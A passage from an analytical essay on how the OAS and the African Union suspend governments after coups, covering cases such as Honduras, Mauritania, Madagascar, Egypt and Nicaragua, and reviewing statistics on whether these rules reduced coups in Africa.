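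Under Article 21, if the special session finds that an interruption has occurred and that diplomacy has failed, it "shall take the decision to suspend" by a two-thirds vote, which is 23 of the 34 states that signed the Charter. Article 21 is firmer than the Protocol, which says "may", but it doesn't mention alterations. A president who has rewritten the constitution to suit himself could argue that Article 20 permits other decisions against him but that Article 21 does not permit suspension. Article 19 supports the opposite reading, since it treats both interruptions and alterations as obstacles to taking part.

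Article 22 requires that "the situation that led to suspension has been resolved" before a state can return, followed by another two-thirds vote. It does not mention elections. Article 3 lists free and fair elections among the essential elements of democracy, along with human rights and the separation of powers, so the members could reasonably demand an election or more, but they could also decide to accept less.

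On paper, this still differs greatly from the old OAU practice of seating whoever controlled the capital. *Democratic Legitimacy as a Criterion for Recognizing a Government* argues that taking part in the OAS now depends on electoral legitimacy as well as control of territory.

### Venezuela in 2002 and Honduras in 2009

The first coup under the Charter came seven months later. Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez on the night of 11 April 2002, and a business leader, Pedro Carmona, took over, dissolved the legislature and promised elections within a year. The Permanent Council condemned the takeover and called a special session of the General Assembly for 18 April. Loyal officers and large crowds brought Chávez back to office by the 14th, before the Assembly could meet.

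Honduras tested the charter more fully. The army deposed President Manuel Zelaya on 28 June 2009, after he ignored a Supreme Court order to cancel a referendum connected with presidential term limits (BBC's *OAS lifts Honduras suspension after Zelaya agreement*). The OAS General Assembly set out its demands on 1 July. On 4 July, six days after Zelaya's removal, the OAS suspended Honduras under Article 21, having found that the new government refused to comply and that diplomacy had failed. American officials meanwhile declined to call the events a military coup.

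The United States and the OAS still could not persuade the interim government, led by Roberto Micheletti, to take Zelaya back, according to VOA's *Honduras Readmitted to OAS* (2011). The government had an alternative to restoring him, a presidential election that had been scheduled for November since before the coup. Micheletti did not run, and Porfirio Lobo won and took office in January 2010.

Many in the region thought that recognising this vote would let the coup succeed. Dougherty (2011), in *Following the return of former president Manuel Zelaya, OAS votes to reinstate*, calls the vote a largely unrecognised election under an illegal regime. Legler recalls that many felt betrayed when Washington, in its critics' view, dropped a commitment not to recognise the winner unless Zelaya first returned to office. The dates support the view that recognition helped the coup, because Zelaya's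 term was due to end in January and the people who removed him had to hold out for only seven months. After that, an elected successor would be in office and Zelaya would have no term left to complete.

The election was arguably acceptable because the coup government had not called it to get out of trouble, and its leader did not use it to stay in power. Refusing to deal with any winner would have left Honduras with no way to return to the OAS and punished a new president for his predecessor's acts.

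That is a good argument for readmitting Honduras at some point, but a much weaker one for dropping the demand that Zelaya return first, which was the only condition that would have denied the plotters what they wanted. An officer considering a coup late in a president's term could conclude that afterwards he only has to wait for the next scheduled vote.

The OAS required more than an election before it readmitted Honduras. It kept the country suspended for about 16 months after Lobo took office, and readmitted it only after Lobo and Zelaya had signed a reconciliation agreement in Cartagena on 22 May 2011, with the presidents of Colombia and Venezuela as mediators. Zelaya then came home. The suspension helped bring about his return but did not restore him to office. The resolution of 1 June, included in *Identical letters dated 15 July 2011 from the Permanent Representative of Honduras* (Flores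 Flake, 2011), welcomes the agreement and does not mention the election. The Government of Canada (2011) also credited Lobo's own steps. The vote was 32 to 1. Ecuador, which voted against, wanted criminal charges against the coup's leaders, according to *Brazil votes to allow Honduras to return to OAS* (Giraldi, 2011).

### Presidents who erode democracy

In *25 años defendiendo la democracia*, Ratzlaff (2026) counts only four leaders in Latin America and the Caribbean whom their own armed forces have removed since the Charter: Chávez in 2002, Aristide in 2004, Zelaya in 2009 and Bolivia's president in 2019. The region no longer has any military governments. But Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave half of the countries that signed the Charter a lower score in 2025 than in 2002. Ratzlaff attributes much of this decline to elected leaders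 who abolish term limits, attack the press or govern under states of emergency, and finds that the OAS has often acted too late.

Part of the difficulty is that a coup happens on a particular day, while democratic erosion takes many steps, few of which look like the end of democracy at the time. A president who controls the legislature and the courts can also make each step formally legal, which makes it hard to call the result "unconstitutional". Much of the rest of the difficulty is political. Legler observes that left-wing and right-wing governments both shield their allies, and that OAS members have taken no collective action over Nayib Bukele's undermining of democracy in El Salvador since 2019.

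Legler nevertheless defends the Charter as modestly useful because it lets the OAS help before a collapse. In June 2026 the General Assembly backed a high-level mission to Bolivia, where unrest was threatening the elected government, according to Jovem Pan's *OEA encerra assembleia no Panamá com defesa da democracia*. The mission went in July. Its purpose was to help a government against its opponents, though, so it doesn't answer the complaint about governments that themselves undermine democracy. Guatemala has asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on the right to democracy in the Charter, which might give members a firmer text to argue from.

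### Nicaragua in 2026

Nicaragua is an extreme case because there was no promise of elections to evaluate. On 19 July 2026 President Daniel Ortega, who has held office for almost two decades, announced that the country would hold no more elections. A first attempt to call a meeting of foreign ministers, on 5 August, fell short of the 18 votes it needed. A second attempt passed on 19 August by 29 votes, with Brazil against and Mexico abstaining, according to Diario Libre's *La OEA aprueba reunión de cancilleres para abordar la crisis política* (2026). Brazil thought the meeting premature, and Mexico feared that it would turn a political crisis into a question of regional security.

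The Council based its decision on Article 61 of the OAS's founding treaty, which provides for urgent meetings, and also cited the Democratic Charter (NTN24, *La democracia representativa ya no existe en Nicaragua*, 2026). The OAS could no longer suspend Nicaragua, which had given notice in 2021 and left in November 2023. A government that expects to be suspended can leave first, although it must give two years' notice.

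On 2 October the ministers agreed by consensus to set up a group of countries to seek talks with Nicaragua. They held that leaving the OAS does not free Nicaragua from its human rights obligations, but the organisation cannot impose collective sanctions on it, according to Teleamazonas' *La OEA acuerda crear un grupo de negociación con Nicaragua* (2026). The resolution demands the release of political prisoners, the return of citizenship to exiles and credible electoral authorities with international observers. Infobae's *La OEA aprueba una resolución sobre Nicaragua* (2026) reports that the resolution gives the group 30 days to start work and 60 days to recommend diplomatic and legal measures short of force.

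Ten countries joined, including the United States and Brazil. They had announced no progress towards talks by 30 November, two days before their recommendations were due, according to Infobae's *Nicaragua no da señales de diálogo a dos días del plazo* (2026). On the day of the deadline, an opposition movement asked them for tougher measures, Montero writes in *Plantean a la OEA mayor presión contra el régimen de Nicaragua*.

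Even an agreement to talk might achieve little. Félix Maradiaga, an opposition leader whom the government has stripped of his nationality, says in Infobae's *Es ilusorio pensar que Ortega se moverá con gestiones diplomáticas* (2026) that Ortega and his wife and co-president, Rosario Murillo, have repeatedly used dialogue to gain time and ease pressure, then broken their commitments. He wants incentives that depend on verified changes. The former legislator Enrique Sáenz argues in the same article that only the United States can put effective pressure on Ortega.

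### The United States as a member

The United States has accepted the same rules. President Bill Clinton sent the Washington Protocol to the Senate in 1994 (Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), and the country ratified it that June. Secretary of State Colin Powell attended the adoption of the Democratic Charter in Lima. Article 1 of that charter obliges the American government to promote and defend democracy, and the grounds for suspension apply to the United States as they do to Honduras.

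The United States has enforced the Charter inconsistently. Legler notes that it did not support using the Charter to help Aristide before his fall in 2004, and that in recent years it has appeared to use the Charter against left-wing opponents while overlooking the conduct of its friends. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, Washington did not appear committed to a firm election date there. Members have also acted collectively under the Charter more against small and medium-sized states than against the largest ones, although Legler sees growing threats to democracy in Brazil, Mexico and the United States. Neither the Protocol nor the Charter lets a member veto its own suspension, but it is much less certain that the other members could make a suspension matter to the United States, the strongest among them.

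## The African Union's rules against coups, 1997 to 2014

The African Union suspends governments after coups more often than any other regional organisation. Its rules also bar coup leaders from standing in the election meant to restore constitutional order, which neither the American aid ban nor the Inter-American Democratic Charter does. African leaders built these rules in stages between 1997 and 2012. Their responses to coups in Mauritania, Madagascar and Egypt showed how far they would go to stop coup leaders from regaining respectability by winning elections.

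### From Harare to Lomé

Soldiers overthrew Sierra Leone's elected president, Tejan Kabbah, on 25 May 1997, shortly before the OAU's ministers met in Harare. In a decision reprinted in *A Strong Norm for Democratic Governance in Africa* (Leininger, 2014), the ministers condemned the coup, asked every African country not to recognise the new rulers, and appealed to ECOWAS to help restore constitutional order. This broke with the practice of letting whoever held the capital take the country's seat, but the decision applied only to Sierra Leone and set out no procedure for later coups.

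At Algiers in July 1999, the heads of state set a one-year deadline for governments that had taken power unconstitutionally since the Harare meeting to restore constitutional rule. The deadline applied to the Comoros, Congo-Brazzaville, Guinea-Bissau and Niger, according to Omorogbe. A year later, the Organization of African Unity's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa* welcomed the return of democratic government in Niger and Guinea-Bissau. The deadline may have helped, but Niger's ruler also had a reason of his own to hold a vote, because he wanted European aid. Azali Assoumani of the Comoros and Denis Sassou Nguesso of Congo-Brazzaville kept power and won presidential elections in 2002.

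The next summit, in Lomé in July 2000, adopted a general rule. The summit's host, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo, had taken power in a coup in 1967. The Organization of African Unity's *Declaration on the Framework for an OAU Response to Unconstitutional Changes* (2000), or Lomé Declaration, defines four situations as an unconstitutional change of government. In the first three, the military, mercenaries or rebels overthrow a democratically elected government. In the fourth, a government refuses to hand over power after losing a free and fair election.

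Odinkalu finds that a drafting committee had proposed a much longer list, which also covered governments that refuse to call an election when their term ends, manipulate the constitution to prevent a democratic change of government, or rig a vote. The heads of state decided to "restrict the definition" to the four situations. Only the fourth can apply to a sitting president, and only if he has lost a fair election, so the definition does not cover a president who falsifies the count.

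The same summit adopted the Constitutive Act, the African Union's founding treaty. Article 4(p) lists "condemnation and rejection of unconstitutional changes of governments" among the Union's principles. Article 30 made exclusion a treaty obligation by barring governments that come to power unconstitutionally from the Union's activities. The Act did not define an unconstitutional change, so which governments could be excluded still depended on the restricted list from Lomé.

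### From a coup to a suspension

The procedure starts with an immediate public condemnation, which the Lomé Declaration asks the organisation's chairman and chief official to issue. The matter then goes to the Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 member states that began work in 2004. Its founding protocol gives it the power to "institute sanctions whenever an unconstitutional change of Government takes place". Unlike in the OAS, a suspension therefore does not have to wait for a summit or a two-thirds vote of the whole membership.

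The Council can act quickly. After Sudan's coup of 25 October 2021, it met the next day and suspended the country, the 22nd suspension by political scientist Elin Hellquist's count (*The Continental Voice*, Verfassungsblog, 2021). A 2017 study cited in Bourekba and Pérez Marginet's *From Non-Interference to Non-Indifference?* (2025) found suspensions in 92% of cases since 2003 and sanctions in 67%. But the Council sometimes waits. When Sudan's army removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after mass protests, the Council gave the officers 15 days to hand over power to civilians, then another 60, and suspended Sudan only after security forces had killed more than a hundred protesters.

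Under the Lomé Declaration, the new rulers have up to six months to restore constitutional order. Meanwhile, the organisation's chief official is supposed to find out what they intend and arrange "discreet moral pressure" from African leaders. If the new rulers still "stubbornly" refuse, the organisation should add targeted sanctions, such as visa bans, limits on official contacts and trade restrictions, while trying to spare ordinary citizens.

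The word "stubbornly" helped any junta with a transition timetable, because a ruler who has announced an election date can deny that he is refusing anything. The African Union's Peace and Security Council discussed the problem at a retreat in Ezulwini, Swaziland, in December 2009. The resulting Ezulwini framework proposed reviewing the word so that every unconstitutional government would be accountable "without any qualification", and cutting the six months to three (African Union).

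Sanctions beyond suspension remain much less predictable. The Union's Assembly of heads of state may impose "punitive economic measures", but according to Amani Africa's *Is the AU addressing the challenges to effective enforcement of its norm*, there is no common framework for which sanctions to use and when. Neighbours and donors have imposed most of the economic pressure. For example, surrounding states blockaded landlocked Burundi after an army takeover in the 1990s, and Odinkalu notes that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights upheld the blockade as legitimate.

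The Council also decides when a suspension ends. The *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, a treaty that African Union members adopted in 2007, requires the Council to lift sanctions "once the situation that led to the suspension is resolved", but does not require an election first. Hellquist finds that the Council has usually been satisfied once detained leaders are free and a civilian-led transitional authority is in place.

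Mali showed how little the African Union can require before readmitting a country after a coup. The Union readmitted Mali within weeks of its August 2020 coup, after the coup leader, Assimi Goïta, had vetted a civilian transitional administration. The Institute for Security Studies' *African coups are making a comeback* recounts that Goïta overthrew that administration the following May. The African Union's rule can allow readmission on the promise of an election, whereas Section 7008 would have required the United States to wait for an elected government before resuming aid.

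### What a suspended government loses

The one thing a state is certain to lose after a coup is its seat. The Lomé Declaration excluded a coup government from meetings of ministers and heads of state, and the later treaties extend this exclusion to the Union's activities in general. The state must still pay its contributions and meet its human rights obligations. The Charter also requires the Union to maintain diplomatic contacts with the state, and Hellquist notes that these often increase after a suspension because the Union sends envoys and mediators.

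The African Union has little money to withhold, so its suspensions hurt mainly when others act on them. Leininger reports that foreign donors paid for more than two thirds of the Union's programme budget in the early 2010s. In 2010 its Assembly told members not to recognise coup governments and called on the United Nations to refuse them accreditation. The UN General Assembly had already embarrassed Madagascar's new ruler, Andry Rajoelina, in September 2009 by refusing to let him speak after southern African states objected.

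Donors and lenders can also cite a suspension as a judgement by other African governments, which makes it harder for a junta to dismiss their pressure as foreign interference. But the penalties may hurt people other than those who took power. The United States withdrew Madagascar's duty-free access to its market from January 2010, and many of the workers who made clothing for export lost their jobs, while Rajoelina stayed in office for another four years.

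### Why the Union barred coup leaders from standing

The Lomé Declaration did not ban coup leaders from standing in elections. A coup leader could take power, organise an election, win it and present his victory as the return of constitutional order. François Bozizé did this in the Central African Republic, where he seized power in 2003 and won the presidency in 2005.

In the invented example from the first section, the threat of a penalty made an election the winner's best choice, and a coup attempt was worth only 0.30 to the plotter. That figure assumes that voters choose freely, which makes an election worth 0.5 to him. Suppose instead that he can stand himself, with the state's money, police and broadcaster behind him, and has a 0.9 chance of winning. If defeat is worth nothing to him, the election is worth 0.9, and the attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.6, is worth 0.6 × 0.9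 = 0.54. The penalty no longer matters, because he would hold an election anyway. A plotter whose status quo is worth 0.40 would now attempt a coup. If outsiders can keep him off the ballot, the attempt is worth 0.30 again and he is deterred.

A ban on candidacy can deter more coups but still lead to fewer elections after those that happen. If the penalty is weak and lowers a coup leader's chance of keeping power without a vote only to 0.6, a leader who would otherwise have held an election will do better by not holding one if he is banned from standing.

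Article 25(4) of the Charter, the eligibility rule, bars people who took power by a coup, or by any other unconstitutional change, from taking part in the vote that is supposed to restore democracy. It also bars them from holding any position of responsibility in their state's political institutions. Other parts of Article 25 allow for trials and forbid member states to shelter coup leaders. The Union's Commission, its permanent staff body, at first planned only another declaration. It then argued for a binding treaty, partly because the organisation had already adopted so many declarations, according to the Cambridge article *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*.

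The treaty needed 15 ratifications and did not come into force until February 2012. In the meantime, events in Mauritania and Guinea showed why it barred coup leaders from standing in elections. Mauritania's coup leader won the presidential election held after his coup, in July 2009. In Guinea, Captain Moussa Dadis Camara took power in December 2008, promised not to stand for president and then hinted that he would. In September 2009 soldiers killed more than 150 people at a stadium rally against his expected candidacy.

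The African Union's Assembly adopted the ban as a decision in early 2010, without waiting for the Charter to take effect. It also announced sanctions against any member state that instigates or supports an unconstitutional change of government in another state. Because this was an Assembly decision, it was addressed to all member states, including those that had not ratified the Charter.

### Mauritania, 2005 to 2009

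Mauritania had two coups in three years, and their leaders made opposite choices about standing for president. In August 2005 Colonel Ely Ould Mohamed Vall and other officers overthrew Maaouya Ould Taya, who had himself taken power in a coup in 1984. The Union suspended the country, although many Mauritanians welcomed the change. The junta barred its own members from standing in the presidential election, held it in March 2007 and handed over to the winner, Sidi Ould Cheikh Abdallahi. The Charter was not yet in force, so no treaty obliged the officers to accept this restriction.

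Abdallahi had been president for 16 months when, on 6 August 2008, he tried to dismiss General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, the commander of the presidential guard and a leading figure in the 2005 coup. Aziz's men arrested Abdallahi the same day. The Union suspended Mauritania again and demanded Abdallahi's return to office. In February 2009, after the six months allowed by the Lomé Declaration had passed, the Peace and Security Council added travel bans and asset freezes. By then the junta had announced an election for June, and in April Aziz resigned as junta leader so that he could run.

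Aziz's opponents planned to boycott the vote. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, led the mediation that produced an agreement in Dakar in early June. The two sides formed a joint transitional government, postponed the election to 18 July and arranged for Abdallahi to resign formally. Aziz won in the first round with just over half of the vote, and his main opponents alleged fraud. By the time he took office in August, the Union had lifted its sanctions. He remained president for ten years, and in January 2014 his fellow heads of state made him the Union's chairman for the year.

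The pressure on Aziz led his opponents to take part in an election they would otherwise have boycotted. It also led Abdallahi, the ousted president, to consent to the arrangement, if only because he had few alternatives. But Abdallahi did not complete his term, and Aziz kept the power he had seized. An officer elsewhere could reasonably conclude that he could keep power after a coup by enduring about a year of isolation and then winning an election.

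### Madagascar, 2009 to 2014

In Madagascar, outsiders eventually did keep the coup leader, Rajoelina, off the ballot. A former mayor of the capital, he had led months of protests against President Marc Ravalomanana when part of the army mutinied. On 17 March 2009 Ravalomanana handed power to a group of senior officers, who passed it to Rajoelina. The constitutional court approved, even though he was 34 and the constitution required a president to be at least 40. A resignation and a court ruling can help coup plotters with the US government, but the Union still suspended Madagascar on 20 March.

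Rajoelina promised elections within two years and then repeatedly put them off. Power-sharing agreements signed in Maputo and Addis Ababa collapsed. In March 2010 the Union imposed travel bans and asset freezes on him and more than a hundred of his supporters, with little visible effect.

The Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc that led the mediation, proposed that neither Rajoelina nor Ravalomanana should stand. Both had agreed by January 2013. Then Ravalomanana's wife registered as a candidate, and Rajoelina registered too, after the deadline. Madagascar's electoral court at first accepted both candidacies. The regional bloc, the Union and the donors helping to fund the election all objected, and in August a newly constituted court removed both candidates and another former president from the list.

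Hery Rajaonarimampianina, who had been Rajoelina's finance minister and had his support, won the run-off in December. The Union readmitted Madagascar in January 2014, and the new president then kept Rajoelina out of the government.

Rajoelina, the coup leader, therefore lost office through an election he could not enter, unlike his counterpart in Mauritania. This took nearly five years, compared with less than one in Mauritania. The example above would lead us to expect such a delay from a ruler who faces a weak penalty and cannot stand, although the quarrel over power-sharing would have delayed the vote anyway. The settlement also treated Rajoelina and Ravalomanana the same way, so the plotters succeeded in removing Ravalomanana. Rajoelina only had to wait until 2018, when he won the presidency, which he held until soldiers removed him in October 2025. The second half of Article 25(4), on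 positions of responsibility, has no time limit, but the Union did not use it to stop him.

### Egypt, 2013 to 2014

On 3 July 2013 Egypt's army, under the defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, removed Mohamed Morsi, who had been elected president a year before. While American officials avoided saying whether this was a coup, the Peace and Security Council suspended Egypt within two days. Egypt is one of the most powerful states in the Union, so its suspension was a strong sign that the rule applied to large countries as well as small ones.

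The Egyptian government objected that it had never joined the Charter. The objection was weak because Egypt was a party to the Constitutive Act, and the Assembly's 2010 decision had extended the eligibility rule beyond the Charter's parties. Egypt's political argument was better, because huge crowds had demanded Morsi's departure and the Union had not suspended Egypt in 2011, when the army took over from Hosni Mubarak during an earlier uprising.

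The Union appointed a high-level panel that tried to define a legitimate popular uprising, and Odinkalu lists its five tests. The government must have become totally authoritarian, and there must be no working constitutional way to replace it. The protests must draw people from all walks of life and remain peaceful, and the military must not be the one to remove the government. These tests are hard to apply, and Odinkalu doubts that peaceful protest could often bring down a totally authoritarian government. But Morsi's removal clearly fails the last test, because the army carried it out.

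The generals had said they did not intend to rule, but Sisi stood for president in May 2014 and won with about 96% of the vote. International observers judged that the election fell short of democratic standards. On 17 June the Union readmitted Egypt. According to Bourekba and Pérez Marginet, it said the case should be "viewed in light of the unique set of circumstances". The Union's chairman at the time was Aziz, who had also led a coup and then been elected president, in 2009.

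The decision can be defended on practical grounds. Sisi was firmly in control, and continuing the suspension would have kept a major African state out of the Union for years with little prospect of removing him. Several of Egypt's neighbours had argued for leniency from the start. But this reasoning is hard to limit to Egypt, because every coup has unusual circumstances and the Union's phrase does not specify which of them excuse a coup leader's candidacy. Bourekba and Pérez Marginet conclude that the Union put stability before its own rules.

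The Union readmitted Egypt five months after Madagascar. Rajoelina had needed donors' money for his election and faced a united regional bloc. Sisi had the support of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, which pledged $12 billion within about a week of the coup, far more than the Union or most Western donors could have withheld. The Union enforced its eligibility rule against a poor, isolated government but not against a well-financed one. Several coup leaders after 2020 followed Sisi's example.

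### A "club of incumbents"

Omorogbe asked whether the Union had become "a club of incumbents", a phrase that gave a broader criticism its name. According to this criticism, presidents wrote the rules to protect themselves from their soldiers, and left themselves free to rig elections and extend their terms. For example, the Union did not suspend Niger in 2009 while President Mamadou Tandja was changing the constitution to stay in power, but it refused to recognise the soldiers who removed him in 2010.

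According to a count cited by Odinkalu, leaders in 18 African states removed or altered term limits 24 times between 2002 and 2020. Ndzana Ndzana (2025), in *Rethinking The African Union's Response to Civilian Coups*, finds that the Union has no effective answer to such changes, citing Congo, Uganda and Togo as examples. The Union also took no position in 2021 when Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, froze parliament and took emergency powers in a self-coup. Tunisia later joined the Peace and Security Council, which is responsible for judging unconstitutional changes of government.

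The Union's texts would allow it to do more. Article 23(5) of the Charter added a fifth situation to the Lomé list, any constitutional amendment that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". The Ezulwini framework also opposed manipulating constitutions to hold on to power. *Presidential Term Limits and the African Union* (Wiebusch and Murray, 2019) argues that the Union should use these provisions to monitor such amendments more actively. But under Article 10, amendments should rest on national consensus, "obtained if need be, through referendum", so a president who controls the referendum can claim to have met that standard.

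The Union has sometimes acted against an incumbent. It suspended Côte d'Ivoire in December 2010, when President Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave after losing an election. The case fitted the fourth situation in the Lomé Declaration unusually well, because Gbagbo had allowed a vote and international observers could certify that he had lost it.

Odinkalu replies to the critics that the rule was never meant to protect incumbents as such. He traces it to a wider bargain of the early 1990s, in which governments would hold credible elections and leave when their terms ended, and in return would be protected from coups. He argues that a president who breaks his side of the bargain has no claim to that protection. A 1991 conference in Kampala called for constitutional limits on leaders' time in office, and within about four years 37 African states had revised their constitutions, 33 of them adding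 presidential term limits. The African Commission found that Nigeria's military rulers had violated their citizens' rights by annulling the 1993 presidential election.

This is a persuasive account of what many reformers wanted, but less so of what the heads of state agreed to, since in 2000 they considered most of the missing half of the bargain and voted to leave it out. Hellquist suggests they did so because leaders drafting a sanctions rule consider whether they might one day be its targets, and a rule limited to coups threatens few people who already hold office.

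Officers can also use the gap as an excuse for a coup. President Alpha Condé of Guinea pushed through a new constitution that let him run for a third term, and Doumbouya cited this when he overthrew Condé in 2021. Issaka Souaré, a researcher quoted by the Institute for Security Studies, says nobody can know whether this was Doumbouya's real motive, but he wants the Union to remove the pretext anyway.

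Courts may be better placed to do this than a council of governments, although they are slow. In 2021 the East African Court of Justice held that Burundi's constitutional court had violated the regional bloc's treaty by allowing President Pierre Nkurunziza a third term in 2015, but Nkurunziza had died in June 2020, near the end of that term.

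## Whether the rules reduced the number of coups

In 2014 there was good reason to think Africa's anti-coup rules were working. In *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état*, Souaré (2014) counted 88 successful military coups on the continent between 1952 and 2012, 63 of them before 1990 and only 10 after the Lomé Declaration of July 2000. He attributed the decline to the policy of the OAU and the African Union, along with regional organisations, foreign partners and "other factors". He did not expect military coups to disappear soon, but thought their end "achievable in the long run".

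The next few years seemed to support his view. In *Silent Guns*, Schiel, Faulkner and Powell (2017) reported that September that Africa had gone two years without an attempted coup. They thought hostile reactions to past coups had deterred potential plotters. Two months later Zimbabwe's army pushed out Mugabe, and in August 2020 Mali's army began a new run of coups. In *Coup d'état continues to surge*, Dersso and Shewadeg (2025) count eleven coups in nine African states from 2020 to December 2025.

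### Yearly rates

Souaré's counts average 1.7 successful coups a year from 1952 to 1989, 1.4 from 1990 until the Lomé Declaration, and 0.8 from then until the end of 2012. His first figure is low partly because most of Africa was still under colonial rule in the 1950s. *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* (Soumahoro, 2023) starts in 1960 and gives an average of 2.2 a year until 1989. Soumahoro gives only averages, so the table shows approximate counts calculated from them. Powell, Reynolds and Chacha (2021), writing for ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, use the Powell and Thyne dataset and divide the later years into periods before and after the African Union began.

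| Years | Successful coups in Africa | Coups a year | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | 63 | 1.7 | Souaré |
| 1960–1989 | about 66 | 2.2 | Soumahoro |
| Cold War | 67 | 2.2, if counted from 1960 | Powell, Reynolds and Chacha |
| 1990 to July 2000 | 15 | 1.4 | Souaré |
| 1990–1999 | about 16 | 1.6 | Soumahoro |
| 1990–2001 | 16 | 1.3 | Powell, Reynolds and Chacha |
| July 2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 | Souaré |
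| 2000–2019 | about 16 | 0.8 | Soumahoro |
| 2002 to October 2021 | 21 | 1.1 | Powell, Reynolds and Chacha |
| 2020–2025 | 11 | 1.8 | Dersso and Shewadeg |

Five of the 21 coups since 2002 in the ACCORD article took place in the last fifteen months it covers. Without them, the average is about 0.9 a year, close to the averages from the other two counts.

On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger mutinied against the military government, which put the mutiny down with the help of Russian paramilitaries, according to New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026). If no other coup succeeded in 2026, the total since 2020 is still eleven at the end of that year, an average of about 1.6 a year.

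Africa had 27 independent states at the end of 1960 and has 54 now, so the same number of coups now means a lower risk for each state. An average state could expect a coup about every 20 years at the Cold War rate, about every 65 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019, and about every 30 years at the rate since 2020. Coups are much more common than they were in the 2000s, but still less common per state than during the Cold War.

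The fall in coups after the Lomé declaration could be due to chance, because the numbers are small. Souaré counts 15 coups in the ten and a half years before the declaration and 10 in the twelve and a half years after it. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The figures up to 2019 are stronger evidence of a fall, since on Soumahoro's averages that probability is below one in twenty. The evidence for a rise since 2020 is stronger still, because if the rate had stayed at 0.8 a year, there would be only about a 1% chance of eleven or more coups in six years. All these calculations assume that coups are independent of each other, which is not quite true, since Mali and Burkina Faso each had two in quick succession.

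### What the sources count as a coup

The counts in the table differ in what they include. Souaré counts military coups, while Powell and Thyne also count seizures of power by other state insiders. Dersso and Shewadeg include Chad in 2021, where the army took over after the president died. They also include Guinea-Bissau in 2025, although they believe the president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, orchestrated that coup to avoid losing an election. According to PressAfrik's *Guinée-Bissau*, he has always denied this, and in October 2026 the new authorities began purging his associates from the army and the government. If he did stage it, it was closer to a self-coup, and a dataset that excludes self-coups should leave it out. Okafor and Nwajiaku (2025) count "at least five" successful coups in West Africa between 2020 and 2023. They list Mali once, but Dersso and Shewadeg's total requires counting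 it twice.

The definition of a coup also affects how well the rules appear to have worked. Soumahoro writes that since 2003 the African Union has suspended every country that had a coup, except Chad. This is true only if Mugabe's fall in Zimbabwe in 2017 was not a coup, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) treats it as one. An organisation that avoids calling an event a coup improves its apparent record of both preventing and punishing coups.

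Attempts are a better measure of deterrence than successes, because plotters decide whether to try, while success depends largely on the loyalty of other soldiers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts 214 attempts in Africa from 1960 to 2023, of which 106 succeeded. According to *Understanding Africa's Coups*, there were about four attempts a year between 1960 and 2000, and less than half as many a year from the Lomé Declaration to 2017. Powell, Reynolds and Chacha put the fall at nearly 60% compared with the period before the African Union, and nearly 50% compared with the 1990s. But there were more attempts in 2021 than in any year since 1991.

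Attempted coups are harder to count than successful ones. Governments can hide a failed plot or invent one, and it may be unclear whether soldiers wanted power or better pay. New Vision calls the events of August 2026 in Niger a mutiny by disgruntled soldiers, while Russia described them as an attempted coup, according to AllAfrica's *All of Africa Today* (2026).

### Statistical tests

Wobig's doctoral dissertation, *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat* (2013), is one of the few tests that cover more than Africa. *Coup D' tat Prevention* (2017), apparently an unsigned online copy of its opening pages, explains the method. Wobig found "democracy clauses" in the treaties of eight regional organisations. He defined these as provisions that penalise the overthrow of democracy, with suspension as one of the penalties. Between 1991 and 2008, states bound by such a clause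 were less likely to experience a coup attempt, and attempts against them were less likely to succeed. Wobig considered this promising but not conclusive, because the evidence varied widely from case to case. He published an article on the same question in 2015.

A clause could plausibly affect whether coups succeed as well as whether they are attempted. In the first hours of a coup, many officers and officials wait to see who will win. Those who expect sanctions and isolation to bring the new government down have a reason not to join it. Wobig's case studies of Honduras, Mali and Thailand support a narrower claim, that coup leaders considered the treaties when choosing their allies and their public justifications. In Honduras, Micheletti insisted that he had taken office through "an absolutely legal transition". He evidently cared how other governments would classify the event, but this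 concern affected only how he presented the coup and did not prevent it.

Wobig also found that organisations with an anti-coup clause had enforced it very consistently since 2000. They either suspended the coup government or held back after it promised an early election, so a promise could be enough to avoid suspension even when the rules seemed to be working best.

Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, estimated how the probability of a coup in Africa changed over 65 years. They found a meaningful decline associated with the African Union, larger than the one associated with the end of the Cold War. They also controlled for the number of democracies nearby, which could also have explained the decline. The Africa Center, a research institution of the US Defense Department, concludes in its summary of the article that the regional organisations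 have "possibly deterred many more" coups than the record shows.

The decline was no smaller in countries where they expected the Union to have little leverage, which is difficult to interpret. If officers feared losing trade and aid, the rule should have worked best where the Union and its partners could take these away. Perhaps officers feared losing recognition, which matters to every government. Something else may also have reduced coups everywhere at about the same time. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from the data, because nearly every African state belonged to the Union. The test mostly compares Africa before and after the Union began, without a group of similar African states that never came under the rule.

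Both studies end before the recent coups. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), covers some of them. It compares how conditions changed before coups and uses machine learning to find the combinations that make a coup more likely. Economic, political and security shocks all raised the risk. The model gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023, including those in the Sahel, although it was not trained on them. These predictions are impressive, but they don't show whether the same countries would have had more coups without the rules.

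Aya and Tucker (2026), in another IMF paper with the same main title, compared countries that had coups with a weighted group of similar countries that did not. A coup cut economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by around five points in total over the next five years, mainly through lower private consumption and investment. In many cases, sanctions were an important reason for the slowdown. A plotter could reasonably expect a coup to make his country poorer, but households and businesses would bear much of the loss. The prospect of that loss is therefore a weaker deterrent unless he also expects their anger to threaten his hold on power.

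### Why deterrence is hard to measure

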